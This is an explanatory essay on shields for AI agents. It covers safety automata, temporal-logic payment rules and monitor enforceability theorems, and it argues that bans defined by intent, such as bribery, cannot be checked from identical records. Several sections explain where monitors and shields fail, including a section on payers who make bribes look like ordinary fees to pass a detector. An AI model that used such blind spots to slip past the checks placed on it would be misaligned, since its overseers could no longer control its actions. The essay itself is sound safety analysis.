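# Why formal unsafe-state rules cannot express prohibitions defined by intent or social meaning

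## How a shield decides which actions are unsafe

Shielding is a technique for keeping an automated agent within a formal safety rule. Engineers write the rule in logical notation, and a program called a shield checks each action the agent chooses against it. If the action would break the rule, or lead to a state from which the agent could no longer be sure of avoiding a breach, the shield blocks or replaces it. The technique comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers first tried shielding on learning agents in computer games and only recently on robots and self-driving cars. Engineers now build similar rule checkers for agents that run on language models.

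Suppose an agent spends money for its owner, who wants it to keep to a spending limit and not to bribe officials or coerce suppliers. A payment order gives the amount, but not the reason for the payment, what would have happened without it, or what the payer and payee take the money to mean. Whether a payment is bribery or coercion depends on those facts. A shield's rules might therefore be unable to express a ban on either. This could be true in three senses, which are easily confused. The ban might be impossible to state in the shield's vocabulary. Engineers might be able to state it, but only in terms of facts that no sensor or database supplies. Or the shield might be able to check it only after a person or another program has judged the case. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of what a shield receives and what it computes.

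### States, labels and records

Most work on shields models the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which has a set S of states, a set A of actions, a function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function. A state fully describes the situation at one moment. For the paying agent, it includes the account balance, the open invoices, the messages in the inbox and anything else that affects what happens next. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Researchers designed these shields for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time.

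The standard construction comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues. It first discards most of the detail in each state by using an observer function f: S → L to assign the state a label from a set L. A label is a fact given to the checker about a state or an action, such as "amount over 10,000 dollars". A labelling function turns events in the world into labels, and it may be a sensor, a database field, a person or a language model. The paper's running example is a hot-water tank, and the rule for it needs only three labels for the water level: below 1 litre, from 1 to 99 litres, and above 99 litres.

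In one run, the checker receives a sequence of labels and actions, l₀a₀l₁a₁l₂a₂ and so on. The technical literature calls this record a trace. The checker cannot distinguish between two states with the same label. Engineers deliberately leave other details out because a smaller model makes the computation feasible. For a delivery drone, Könighofer and colleagues suggest leaving out the temperature and even the drone's destination, since neither is relevant to whether it hits a building.

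### One payment rule, written out

A rule such as "no transfer above 10,000 dollars unless approval came first" can be written in linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. This logic adds a few operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". The formula G p ("always p") is true at a step if p holds at that step and every later one. X p ("next p") is true if p holds at the next step. p U q ("p until q") is true if q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.

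Let *large* hold at a step where the agent makes a transfer above the threshold, and let *approved* hold at a step where the owner's approval has come in. A first attempt would be ¬large U approved: no large transfer until there is an approval. This is too strict, because "until" requires the approval to arrive eventually, and an agent that never makes a large transfer and never gets an approval would break the rule. The repair is to allow for that case separately:

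(G ¬large) ∨ (¬large U approved)

Logicians abbreviate this as ¬large W approved, where W means "weak until". *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a catalogue of ready-made formulas, lists the same form under "S precedes P". The formula allows an approval and a large transfer in the same step, which is harmless here because the label arrives before the agent acts in each step.

One approval now unlocks every large transfer that follows, which is probably not what the owner had in mind. The "next" operator deals with that. Adding G(large → X(¬large W approved)) means that after each large transfer, starting from the following step, the agent needs a new approval before the next one. (Two approvals in a row still buy only one transfer. Rules of this sort are full of small decisions, and somebody has to make them.)

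A program cannot directly check a formula about the whole future, so the next step is to translate the formula into a safety automaton. This is a machine with a finite number of states, some of them marked safe, that moves between them as it reads each pair of label and action. The simple version of the payment rule needs two safe states, "locked" and "open", and an "error" state that the machine can never leave. The machine starts in "locked", and an approval moves it to "open", where it stays. A large transfer in "locked" without an approval moves it to "error". Anything else leaves the state unchanged.

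| Step | First record | Automaton afterwards | Second record | Automaton afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no approval; pays 400 dollars | locked | no approval; pays 400 dollars | locked |
| 2 | no approval; asks for approval | locked | no approval; pays 25,000 dollars | error |
| 3 | approval arrives; pays 25,000 dollars | open | approval arrives; waits | error |

Both records contain a payment of 25,000 dollars and an approval, and only the order differs. In the second, the approval comes too late, at step 3. A shield would have prevented this record by blocking the payment at step 2. To require a fresh approval for each large transfer, the engineer changes the automaton so that every permitted large transfer returns it to "locked".

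As the second record also illustrates, a rule is a safety property if every record that breaks it has a finite opening part after which no continuation can satisfy the rule. "The agent eventually pays every invoice" is not a safety property, because however long an invoice has gone unpaid, the agent might still pay it later.

An unsafe-state predicate is a yes-or-no condition on labels, such as "the tank is empty", that marks a state as forbidden and can be evaluated at one moment without any memory. The payment rule needs memory, because whether a payment of 25,000 dollars is permitted depends on what happened before it. Engineers can always include this history by pairing each state of the environment with the current state of the automaton. The rule then becomes the simple condition that the automaton is not in "error", so people who work on shields can talk of "unsafe states" without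 losing anything. The added memory depends only on the labels and actions that the automaton has already read.

### From the rule to the shield

The shield can enforce the payment rule by blocking the forbidden action when it comes up, but for other rules that is often too late. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a car heading towards a cliff has to slow down well before the edge. To plan ahead like this, the shield needs some account of how the world can respond to the agent's actions.

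That account is the abstraction of the environment, a second automaton over the same labels and actions. It contains no probabilities and may be very coarse. The only requirement is that every record the real environment can produce keeps this automaton inside its permitted states. The abstraction may therefore include events that never happen, as long as it includes all those that can. In the water tank abstraction, the inflow is between 1 and 2 litres a second when the valve is open and zero when it is closed, and the outflow is between 0 and 1 litres a second.

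The two automata together define a game. A position in the game is a pair of states, one from the rule's automaton and one from the abstraction. In each round, a player called the environment picks the next label, and then a player called the system picks an action. The system wins if play never reaches a position where the rule has been broken while the abstraction still holds. If the environment does something the abstraction excludes, the system wins, because it only has to handle behavior the abstraction allows.

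The central calculation then finds the winning region, which is the set of positions from which the system can keep the rule forever, whatever the environment does. Könighofer and colleagues describe a procedure that finds this region by working backwards. It first marks the unsafe positions as dangerous. It then adds every position from which the environment can answer any action the agent takes with a move that leads to a dangerous position, and repeats this step until there is nothing left to add. The remaining positions form the winning region. The procedure takes time proportional to the size of the game.

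The simple payment rule requires almost no calculation, because in "locked" the agent can always wait. But suppose the rule also covers automatic debits, and the agent can sign a contract that lets a supplier collect 25,000 dollars at any time. After signing, the agent cannot prevent an unapproved debit. The backward procedure therefore marks the position after signing as dangerous, and the shield blocks the signature even though signing moves no money.

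The water tank example shows the same effect with numbers. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry, and the valve has to stay in each setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 positions, and the resulting shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at 2 litres a second, with no outflow, could bring 94 litres up to 100. The 93-litre limit follows from the rule and the abstraction, although nobody wrote it into the rule.

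Once the winning region is known, the shield is almost trivial to build. A preemptive shield acts before the agent chooses. Given the current position and label, it lists all actions that lead to a position in the winning region. A post-posed shield acts after the agent chooses. It allows the chosen action if that action leads into the winning region and otherwise substitutes one that does. The agent can also submit a ranking of actions, and the shield then takes the first safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the rule holds on every record that the shield, agent and environment can produce together, as long as the environment conforms to the abstraction. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, in the sense that each action it blocks would carry a real chance of a breach in some environment consistent with the abstraction.

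The experiments were small, but the results were clear enough. In a driving simulation, the unshielded learner was still hitting walls at the end of training, while a shielded one never crashed. The shield took two seconds to compute. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shield prevented every breach of two rules about when the submarine may surface, without changing the learner's score.

Action masks and cost limits resemble shields but give weaker guarantees. An action mask is a list of forbidden actions that a learning algorithm takes as an extra input at each step. A preemptive shield produces such a list, but a programmer can also write one by hand without solving a game, and then nothing guarantees that the permitted actions won't lead to a state from which a violation is unavoidable. A cost limit is part of a constrained Markov decision process, in which the designer adds a function c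 that assigns a cost to each action in each state. The designer then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost, E[Σ c(sₜ, aₜ)], is at most a limit d. The limit applies to the average over runs, so if each unapproved large transfer has a cost of 1 and d is 0.01, a policy that makes one such transfer in every hundred runs is within the limit.

### What a monitor can enforce

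A shield monitors a single run as it happens and intervenes when necessary. Computer security researchers had studied such mechanisms for years before anyone attached one to a learning agent. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) considered all mechanisms that monitor a program's execution steps and stop it when the next step would break a policy. These include firewalls and most of the protection built into operating systems. He proved that such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties.

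Let a policy be any yes-or-no condition on sets of executions. A monitor observes only the current execution, so its test must apply to each execution by itself. It also can't see the future. If the opening part of an execution fails the test, the monitor has to stop it there, even if some continuation would have passed, because the program might end before reaching that continuation. A failure is therefore final. And if the monitor rejects an execution, it does so after a finite number of steps. Together, these three conditions define a safety property.

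A monitor cannot enforce some sensible policies. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else before delivering, but it cannot make the seller deliver, since the seller can stop acting altogether. Monitors also cannot enforce information-flow policies, because whether a program leaks a secret through some output depends on what the output would have been in other possible executions, which no test on a single execution can capture. Coercion, too, involves a comparison with what would otherwise have happened.

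The converse of the theorem is false, because there are safety properties that no monitor can enforce. One example is "Nobody waits more than a given number of seconds for a resource." This is a safety property because a breach shows after finitely many seconds, but a monitor cannot enforce it because it cannot stop time from passing. If the policy counts execution steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by halting the program.

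A shield can swap one action for another as well as halt a program, but Schneider found that replacing an unacceptable step with an acceptable one makes no material difference to what can be enforced. Monitors can enforce more only when they can hold actions back. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses monitors that suppress a series of actions, let the program carry on as though they had gone through, and release them once the series turns out to be legal. Such monitors can enforce every reasonable safety property and some other properties, such as the requirement that transactions are carried out completely or not at all. However, this works only for actions that can be delayed. A monitor cannot hold back an email while the program waits for a reply, because the reply comes only if the email is sent. Nor can it hold back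 a payment to an outside supplier when the next step depends on the supplier having received the money. Schneider's limit is therefore close to the practical limit for an agent that deals with other people.

Absolute safety is often impossible (a drone cannot rule out every collision if other aircraft fly erratically), so engineers also build shields that allow a small risk. Könighofer and colleagues describe a run of four steps with an overall limit of 10 per cent on the chance of disaster. At each step, the agent can choose an action with a 10 per cent chance of disaster or one with no risk. A common type of shield permits the risky action whenever the agent could still stay within the limit by playing safe from then on. Because this shield counts only future risk and ignores risk already taken, it permits the risky action at every step. An agent that takes it all four times has about a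 34 per cent chance of disaster.

Keeping track of past risks helps but does not solve the problem. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can guarantee a probability limit and also leave every safe policy alone. They explain that the limit applies to the whole tree of possible runs, while a shield observes only one path through it. In their example, chance sends the agent down one of two branches with equal probability, each branch offers a harmless action and a disastrous one, and the limit on disaster is 50 per cent. A policy that chooses the disastrous action on only one branch, whichever it is, stays within the limit. But a shield on the first branch cannot tell what the agent would have done on the second. If it permits the disastrous action on both branches, it lets through a policy that always ends badly, and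 if it blocks the action on either one, it interferes with a safe policy.

### Why engineers trust shields, and on what conditions

The shield's guarantee depends on the rule, the abstraction, and the labels and actions that pass through the shield, not on how the agent works. The guarantee is the same whether the learner is a table of numbers or a huge neural network that nobody understands, even if it is halfway through its training or its rewards push it straight towards the forbidden transfer. This is a serious advantage for an owner who cannot inspect the agent's reasoning. Most other ways of making a learning agent safe work on the learner itself, for example by penalising bad actions during training, and they offer no certainty that the trained agent will never choose one.

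If the real environment does something that the abstraction leaves out, a shield's guarantee stops holding from that moment. If there is no safe action to choose, engineers cannot compute a shield and have to relax the rule or use a fallback such as braking or landing.

A shield also depends on accurate labels. Könighofer and colleagues point out that it can ensure that the agent never reaches a state marked "collision", but not that the vision system has recognised the obstacle. Schneider describes a related problem with a policy that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The automaton enforces this policy only if the condition "Send" covers every way the program can send a message, and some of those ways may be hidden deep in the system. The payment rule has the same weakness. It allows two transfers of 6,000 dollars each without approval, and also a purchase of gift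 cards if nobody classified that as a transfer.

Researchers have since loosened many of the original assumptions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which presents a toolkit for building shields from Python, lists versions for environments the agent only partly observes, for systems that mix continuous and discrete change, and for richer logics that can handle infinite or continuous domains. These extensions cover a much wider range of rules and environments, but they still take the observations or variables in the rule as given.

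Alshiekh and colleagues intended the shield in their self-driving car to enforce general requirements, such as keeping to the lane, stopping at red lights and obeying the speed limit, and the learner to handle subtler matters, such as the driver's preferences and the intentions behind a particular trip. A shield can enforce the approval rule because the amount and the approval are both fields in a payment system. A rule against bribery would need a label that moves the automaton to "error" when the payment is a bribe, but the fields in a payment order, typically the payee, amount, date and a reference, don't show whether it is one.

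## The argument from identical records

An order to pay a bribe can match an order to pay for honest work in every field. A short argument leads from this possibility to the conclusion that a shield's rule cannot state the ban on bribery:

1. A shield's verdict on an action depends only on the record.
2. Some prohibitions have matched pairs: two possible cases that leave the same record, one permitted and the other prohibited.
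3. So no rule over those records states such a prohibition exactly.

A shield of the kind that Alshiekh and colleagues designed takes only labels and actions as input, so identical records always produce the same verdict. If the shield were randomized, identical records would still produce the same probability of blocking.

A rule expresses a prohibition exactly if it forbids every prohibited case and no permitted one. A rule against all payments to consultants would stop every bribe paid through a consultant, but it would also stop much honest business. How small the errors of such a rule can be is a separate question. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to deny that matched pairs exist.

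### When a rule over records can state a prohibition

Let C be the set of possible cases. A case includes everything that bears on whether the act is wrong, such as the payer's reasons and what the payee thought the money was for. Let rec(c) be the record that case c leaves, and let V(c) be the correct verdict on the case, "permitted" or "prohibited". The prohibition is expressible over records if some function g from records to verdicts satisfies V(c) = g(rec(c)) for every c in C.

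A prohibition is expressible over records if and only if cases with the same record always have the same verdict. Suppose first that g exists and that rec(c) = rec(c′). Then V(c) = g(rec(c)) = g(rec(c′)) = V(c′), so the verdicts agree. Now suppose that cases with the same record always have the same verdict. For each record r that some case leaves, pick any such case c and let g(r) = V(c). The choice of c doesn't matter, since all such cases have the same verdict. For records that no case leaves, let g(r) be "permitted". Then g(rec(c)) = V(c) for every case c.

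A single matched pair thus rules out every g. The proof places no restriction on g, which could be a formula, an automaton, a neural network or a table with infinitely many rows. If there are no matched pairs, some function separates the cases, but engineers might still be unable to write it in temporal logic, and a shield could enforce it only if it is a safety property.

C contains possible cases as well as actual ones, so the condition does not hold trivially just because every real payment has its own timestamp and transaction number. A payment that left the account at 10.14 on 3 March could have been for advice or for a permit, with the same timestamp and number either way. A table of correct verdicts for all past transaction numbers would fit the ledger perfectly but would not help judge the next payment.

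Which cases are possible depends on where the agent works. If it can only pay the electricity company's monthly bill, there may be no matched pairs for bribery. They become hard to avoid once the agent can buy services from people who have other relationships and business.

*Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) describes the same condition in software that monitors other software agents for violations of rules of conduct, or "norms". The paper models a monitor as a function that assigns to each run the set of runs that might have taken place, given what the monitor can observe. If every run in the set breaks the norm, the monitor reports a violation, and if every run complies, it reports compliance. If the set contains both kinds of run, it reports what the paper calls "indifference".

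Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, give the example of a speed camera on a stretch of ring road with a limit of 60 miles an hour. Cars travel at 60, 70 or 80, and the camera can tell only whether a car is going faster than 70. It catches every car at 80 but can never confirm that a car kept to the limit, because a car at 60 gives the same reading as one at 70. The argument from identical records applies only where a permitted act and a prohibited one leave the same record. Just as the camera catches cars at 80, a shield can still block a transfer to a licensing officer's private account with "thanks for approving the permit" in the reference line.

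### Two payments to one consultant

Suppose a café owner needs a permit for a terrace. A planning consultant sends her agent an invoice for 4,000 dollars, headed "advice on licence application". The owner approves it and the agent pays. This could have come about in two ways.

In the advice case, the agent pays because the consultant spent an hour explaining which forms to file. In the permit case, the consultant gives the same hour of advice, but the agent pays because the consultant's brother works in the licensing office and will approve the application for a share of the money. The agent and the consultant agreed to this in a phone call that nobody transcribed.

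The record has three steps, each with a label and an action:

- invoice for 4,000 dollars received; ask for approval
- approval received; pay 4,000 dollars
- payment confirmed; file the invoice

The record is the same in both cases. Adding a finer label, such as "payee has a relative in the licensing office", would not distinguish them, because the consultant's brother works there in both. A rule that relied on this label would stop the owner from buying this consultant's advice at all.

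A richer temporal logic does not help either. If two records have the same labels and actions at every step, each basic statement p is true at the same steps in both. The same holds for ¬p, X p, G p and any longer formula, because each operator works only on the truth values of its parts. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, uses a logic with an extra operator K for what an observer knows. K p is true if p holds in every run of the system that fits the observations so far. Both consultant cases fit the observations, so "the observer knows that this is a bribe" is false in both, and "for all the observer knows, this is a bribe" is true in both.

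Adding memory does not help distinguish the two cases, because an automaton that starts in the same state and reads the same symbols ends in the same state. Schneider allows his automata infinitely many states, which some rules require, such as the rule that a variable must always equal the sum of its earlier values. Such an automaton could store the complete record, but the record would be the same in the advice case and the permit case. Probabilities do not help either if the shield computes them from the same labels, since identical records yield identical probabilities. A language model used in place of a formula to read the record would also receive the same input in both cases, so it would have the same chance of giving each answer.

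Sometimes the records diverge later. Bollig describes a system that normally emits the signal p at every step. After a hidden fault, it emits p once more and then r forever, so an observer can detect the fault two steps after it happened. Similarly, the permit might come through suspiciously fast, and an auditor who saw the dates could ask questions. That is too late for a shield, which has to allow or block the payment before the money leaves. Bollig proves that a detector that catches every fault within D steps and raises no false alarms exists exactly when, D steps after a fault, no faulty run still looks the same as a fault-free one. For a shield, D must be zero, so two cases form a matched pair if their records agree up to and including the proposed action, even if they differ afterwards.

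### Missing information and undecidable problems

This limit differs from undecidability, though the two are easy to confuse. A problem is undecidable if no program can answer every instance of it correctly, even though each instance contains everything that determines the answer. The standard example is the halting problem, which Alan Turing studied in 1936. The task is to determine, from a program's text and its input, whether the program will ever stop. The text and input settle the answer, but no general method can find it in every case.

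A prohibition can be expressible and still undecidable. Suppose the owner forbids her agent to start programs that would run forever, and the record contains each program's full text and input. Cases with the same text and input have the same verdict, so the prohibition is expressible over records, but no shield can check it correctly for every program. The consultant example requires hardly any computation, yet even a machine that could solve the halting problem would return the same verdict for both payments because their records are identical.

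Bollig notes that for a finite model in which engineers have marked the hidden fault, a program can decide in polynomial time whether a detector with a given maximum delay is possible. The program can run two copies of the model side by side and search for a matched pair of runs, one faulty and one fault-free, that produce the same observations. To use this method for bribery, however, engineers would first have to decide for every run in the model whether it contains a bribe.

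### Three ways for a fact to be missing

The fact that separates a prohibited case from a permitted one can be missing from the record because nobody logged it, because it concerns someone's state of mind, or because it exists only under an interpretation of what happened. Variations on the consultant example show why better logging helps only with the first of these.

In the example as it stands, a recording of the phone call would have captured the deal. Combining several logs may also be enough. In an example from Bulling and colleagues, a norm requires that exactly one of two facts holds. A monitor that observes only one of the facts cannot determine whether a run complies, but two monitors that each observe a different fact can together classify every run correctly. The café's payment log and the licensing office's own files might complement each other in this way. Where extra sensors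 are too expensive, software can sometimes infer unobserved actions. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) compares a monitor that does this with a traditional one, and reports an average improvement of 74 per cent in one set of tests. Such inference works only if the other observations narrow down what the missing action could have been. In the consultant example they do not, since every logged step fits both a call about forms and a call about the brother.

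In a second version of the example, there is no deal and the consultant never mentions her brother. The agent hires her so that her brother will hear about the fee and return the favour, whereas in the permitted case it hires her for the advice alone. A recording of the call would be the same in both cases, because they differ in the purpose of the payment, which is not an event that a microphone or a database can capture. Engineers can log more of what the agent does, and even the reasoning it writes down, but somebody still has to infer its purpose from that evidence.

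Suppose, finally, that a full transcript records the consultant saying, "My brother will look after your application." In one licensing office, this means that he will check the form for missing pages. In another, everyone involved understands the same words as an offer to approve the form for money. The record could include the name of the office, but somebody would still have to establish what the phrase means there.

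Alechina and colleagues give the more everyday example of a university rule that lecturers must return feedback to students by a deadline. Software can check that a message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text on each part of the work, but it is much harder to check automatically that the feedback is proper. Anyone with access can read the message, but the label "proper" can enter the record only after someone has judged the message against a standard.

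These cases match the three senses in which a shield might be unable to express a ban. When a call is not logged, engineers can supply both the missing label and the sensor. When the ban depends on purpose, they can write the label "pays in order to obtain the permit", but no sensor sets it. When it depends on what a phrase means in a particular office, they cannot add the label until someone has interpreted the phrase. Adding the right label always makes the two records differ, but something outside the shield then has to determine when the label is true.

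### Treating intent as a hidden state

One possible objection is that the payer's intent is just another hidden variable, and engineers already build shields for worlds they cannot fully observe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of switching on a light, which is safe unless there is a gas leak. The shield may have no gas sensor, but it can use everything it has observed to track whether a leak is possible or likely.

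A partially observable Markov decision process adds to the ordinary model a set of observations and a function O(z|s), the probability of observing z in state s. A belief assigns a probability to each state, given the observations and actions so far. To model intent this way, the engineer splits each state of the payment model into two, one in which the payment is for advice and one in which it buys a permit, and marks paying in the "permit" states as forbidden.

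Updating a belief requires knowing the probabilities of all transitions and observations, which Carr and colleagues call "a strong assumption". Their shield avoids this assumption by keeping only a list of the states the agent could be in. It allows an action only if the agent can still guarantee that it will never enter a forbidden state, whichever listed state is the true one. For rules that only forbid states, the shield is valid as long as its model includes every transition that can happen, even if it also includes some that can't. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) uses smaller sub-shields to keep the list of possible states manageable, but its shield still depends on one.

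In the consultant example, the list contains both "advice" and "permit" when the invoice arrives, and the record rules out neither. Paying would be forbidden if the true state were "permit", so the shield blocks the payment in both cases. It therefore bans every payment that could be a bribe, which is much stricter than banning bribes and would make the agent useless for buying professional services.

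The alternative is to use probabilities and accept some risk. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues built a shield of this type for a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*. Between decisions, the shield calculates how likely each move is to end in a collision, and it blocks a move if its risk exceeds that of the safest move by more than a threshold. The calculation uses a given model of how the other player behaves.

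For payments, the corresponding calculation is Bayes' rule. If r is the record, then

P(bribe | r) = P(r | bribe) P(bribe) / [P(r | bribe) P(bribe) + P(r | honest) P(honest)]

Suppose that 2 per cent of the agent's payments to consultants are bribes, and that a record like this one occurs in 4 per cent of bribes and 1 per cent of honest payments. The probability of a bribe is then 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.0098), or about 7.5 per cent, in both the advice case and the permit case. A shield with a threshold of 5 per cent blocks both payments, and one with a threshold of 10 per cent allows both. The estimate is a function of the record, so the proof applies to it as it does to any other g.

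An owner might still want such a shield. But it enforces the rule "make no payment whose estimated risk of being a bribe is above 5 per cent", which an honest payment can break and a bribe can satisfy.

To estimate how often bribes leave a certain record, an engineer also needs past payments that someone has already sorted into bribes and honest payments. Successful bribes are the most likely to be misclassified as honest. Where the parties' conventions determine whether a payment is a bribe, the variable has no value to estimate until someone has decided how to interpret those conventions.

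Detecting intent also differs from detecting a gas leak because people can adapt their behavior to the detector. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues say that cooperative or truly adverse behavior by the other agents may require a more complex model, which they leave outside their paper. A payer who wants a bribe to pass has reason to make it look like an ordinary fee. If the payer succeeds completely, P(r | bribe) equals P(r | honest), the two cancel in Bayes' rule, and the estimated probability of a bribe stays at its initial 2 per cent.

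## Why an action's purpose cannot be read from the action

An agent that hires a consultant for her advice will sometimes act differently from one that hires her to win over her brother. The first might compare her fee with other consultants' fees, or stop paying her once it knows which forms to file. So an auditor might not need to observe an agent's purpose directly. The auditor could work out what an agent with a given purpose would do, and check whether this agent did it.

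Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) turned this idea into a formal test in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, and revised it a year later in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*. They considered two kinds of privacy rule. An "only for" rule lists the permitted purposes. For example, under HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, hospital staff may use a medical record only for purposes such as treatment and billing, unless the patient authorizes more. A "not for" rule forbids one purpose and leaves the others open, like Yahoo's promise not to use the content of customers' emails for marketing. A ban on bribery, so far as it depends on purpose, is a "not for" rule that forbids paying the consultant for the sake of the permit.

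Earlier software for such rules started from actions that somebody had already labelled with a purpose. Tschantz and colleagues wanted to define when such a label is correct. (A rival account, by Jafari (2013) in *Modelling and Enforcing Purpose in Privacy Policies*, defines purposes over an organization's workflows, but somebody still has to work out why a workflow contains the steps it does.)

### Purpose as part of a plan

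One example is a hospital physician who also owns a private practice that uses a new technique to find bone damage in X-rays. He takes a patient's X-ray and sends the medical record to his own practice. He says he needed the test for a diagnosis, which would mean he sent the record for treatment. The hospital's auditor suspects that he sent it to earn the fee.

An action can be for a purpose without being necessary to it. If the physician can reach a diagnosis either by sending the record to a specialist or by ordering an MRI scan, neither is necessary, yet whichever he chooses is for the diagnosis. Tschantz and colleagues therefore require only that the action not be redundant, a condition they take from the philosopher J. L. Mackie's work on causation. An action is redundant if the purpose would be served at least as well without it, with the rest of the sequence unchanged. Sending the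 record is redundant if the X-ray already showed what was wrong and a second opinion would add nothing.

An action can also be for a purpose it fails to achieve. A test that finds nothing was still for diagnosis if the physician ordered it hoping to reach one. On this account, an action is for a purpose if the agent chose it while planning to achieve that purpose.

To make this precise, Tschantz and colleagues use the Markov decision process, the same model that underlies most shields, but they give the reward function a different job. For a purpose p, the reward rᵖ(s, a) measures how well action a in state s serves p. This allows for purposes that nobody ever completes, such as marketing, since there is always more marketing to do. A plan is a strategy σ that selects an action for every state, and its value from state s is the expected discounted total

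V(σ, s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here rᵢ is the reward at step i, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A strategy is optimal for p if no other has a higher value from any state. An agent that acts only for p will follow an optimal strategy.

Discounting already excludes pointless steps that delay a reward, but not those after the last reward, because they don't lower the total. For example, a physician who has made his diagnosis could go on sending the record forever. The model therefore includes an action called Stop, which earns zero and is final. If two optimal strategies differ only in that one sometimes stops sooner and never later, the model excludes the longer one as redundant. Tschantz and colleagues prove that at least one optimal strategy always remains.

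The auditor can now test a record. She lists every course of events that could have produced it, and every course of events that an agent planning only for p could have brought about. If the lists have nothing in common, the agent was not planning only for p. When the record is complete, a program can do this step by step. It computes V*(s), the best value obtainable from each state, and compares it with the value of taking the recorded action and acting optimally afterwards:

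Q*(s, a) = rᵖ(s, a) + γ Σ t(s, a)(s′) V*(s′)

The sum is over possible next states s′, and t(s, a)(s′) is the probability of reaching s′. If Q*(s, a) is below V*(s), the action was not the best one for p. If Q*(s, a) is zero or less and the action was not Stop, it was redundant. Either finding rules out p as the agent's only purpose.

### The X-ray referral

In the hospital model, the physician first takes the X-ray. With probability 0.9, it is clear enough for him to make a diagnosis at once. Otherwise, he has to send it to his practice, whose test produces a diagnosis with probability 0.8. Every diagnosis earns a treatment reward of 12, and every other action earns zero.

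Suppose γ = 0.9. If the X-ray is clear, diagnosing immediately is worth 12, while sending the record first and diagnosing a step later is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. If the X-ray is unclear, sending the record is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64, and stopping is worth nothing. The best strategy for treatment is therefore to send the record only when the X-ray is unclear.

Suppose the auditor finds a record in which the X-ray was clear and the physician sent it anyway. Nobody planning only for treatment would have done that, so the physician broke the rule that such referrals must be only for treatment. In a second record, the X-ray was unclear, the physician sent it, and a diagnosis followed. Someone planning only for treatment would also have sent it.

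Tschantz and colleagues try to show that the second record could also come from a physician who wanted the money. They give profit its own reward function, with 9 for sending the record, whether or not the X-ray is clear, and zero for everything else. Both the 2011 and 2012 versions then mistakenly state that the strategy for treatment is also optimal for profit. When the X-ray is clear, a physician following that strategy diagnoses at once and earns nothing, when sending the record would have earned 9. Strictly speaking, even the second record fails the test for profit, because it ends with a diagnosis that earns nothing, and a physician seeking only profit would have stopped before it.

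Paying the practice its fee of 9 when it delivers a diagnosis, instead of when it receives the record, fixes the example. The most profitable strategy is then to send every X-ray, clear or not, and finish the diagnosis each time.

| Record | Only for treatment? | Only for profit, fee on sending? | Only for profit, fee on diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear X-ray; send; diagnose; stop | ruled out | ruled out | possible |
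| unclear X-ray; send; diagnose; stop | possible | ruled out | possible |

With the repaired rewards, the two strategies differ only on clear X-rays. This patient's X-ray was unclear, so the second record fits both purposes. An auditor who looked at many patients would see the difference quickly, because nine in ten X-rays are clear and only the profit-seeker sends those on.

Observing more patients does not always reveal the physician's purpose. Suppose he sees only patients whose X-rays are unclear, and has two actions, "refer to my practice" and "stop". A referral scores 12 for treatment and 9 for profit, stopping scores zero for both, and after one referral there is nothing more to gain. Referring once and then stopping is then the only non-redundant optimal strategy, whether the goal is treatment or profit. Even a complete list of what a physician would do in every state of the model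 would not show which goal he was pursuing. The auditor could ask what he would do if somebody else owned the practice, but that question concerns a different model and cannot be answered from records of this one.

### What a record can prove

The test can only rule a purpose out. Tschantz and colleagues say proving compliance with an "only for" rule is practically impossible, because in any realistic setting some other purpose could have led to the same actions. They call the physician's position "tenable deniability".

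By ruling out a purpose, the auditor can prove a violation of an "only for" rule, but she can only prove compliance with a "not for" rule. If the rule is "only for treatment" and the record is inconsistent with treatment, the physician violated it. If the rule is "not for profit" and the record is inconsistent with profit, he complied. But if the record is consistent with profit, she can't show that he broke the rule, because the record may also be consistent with treatment.

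A shield against bribery has to stop violations, but no record proves that a payment broke a "not for" rule. Blocking every payment that the shield cannot show to be honest would again stop the honest fee along with the bribe. An owner could instead rewrite the ban as an "only for" rule, such as "pay consultants only for advice". The shield could then stop payments that no one seeking advice would make, such as 4,000 dollars for a form that the licensing office hands out free. It would still let through any bribe paid to a consultant whose advice is worth the fee.

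Tschantz and colleagues suggest that auditors with limited time look only at records that fit the forbidden purpose and no permitted one. They also see these difficulties as a reason for blunter policies, such as forbidding physicians to refer patients to their own practices.

An auditor may not mind the limitation, since a physician who passes the test has at least done what a good physician would do. A later paper by the same researchers, *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (2013), separates two definitions of compliance. Under the "cognitive" definition, an agent complies if it chose its strategy by planning for the permitted purpose without the forbidden information. Under the "behaviorist" definition, the only one an auditor can check, an agent complies if its actions are consistent with such a strategy, whatever its reasons.

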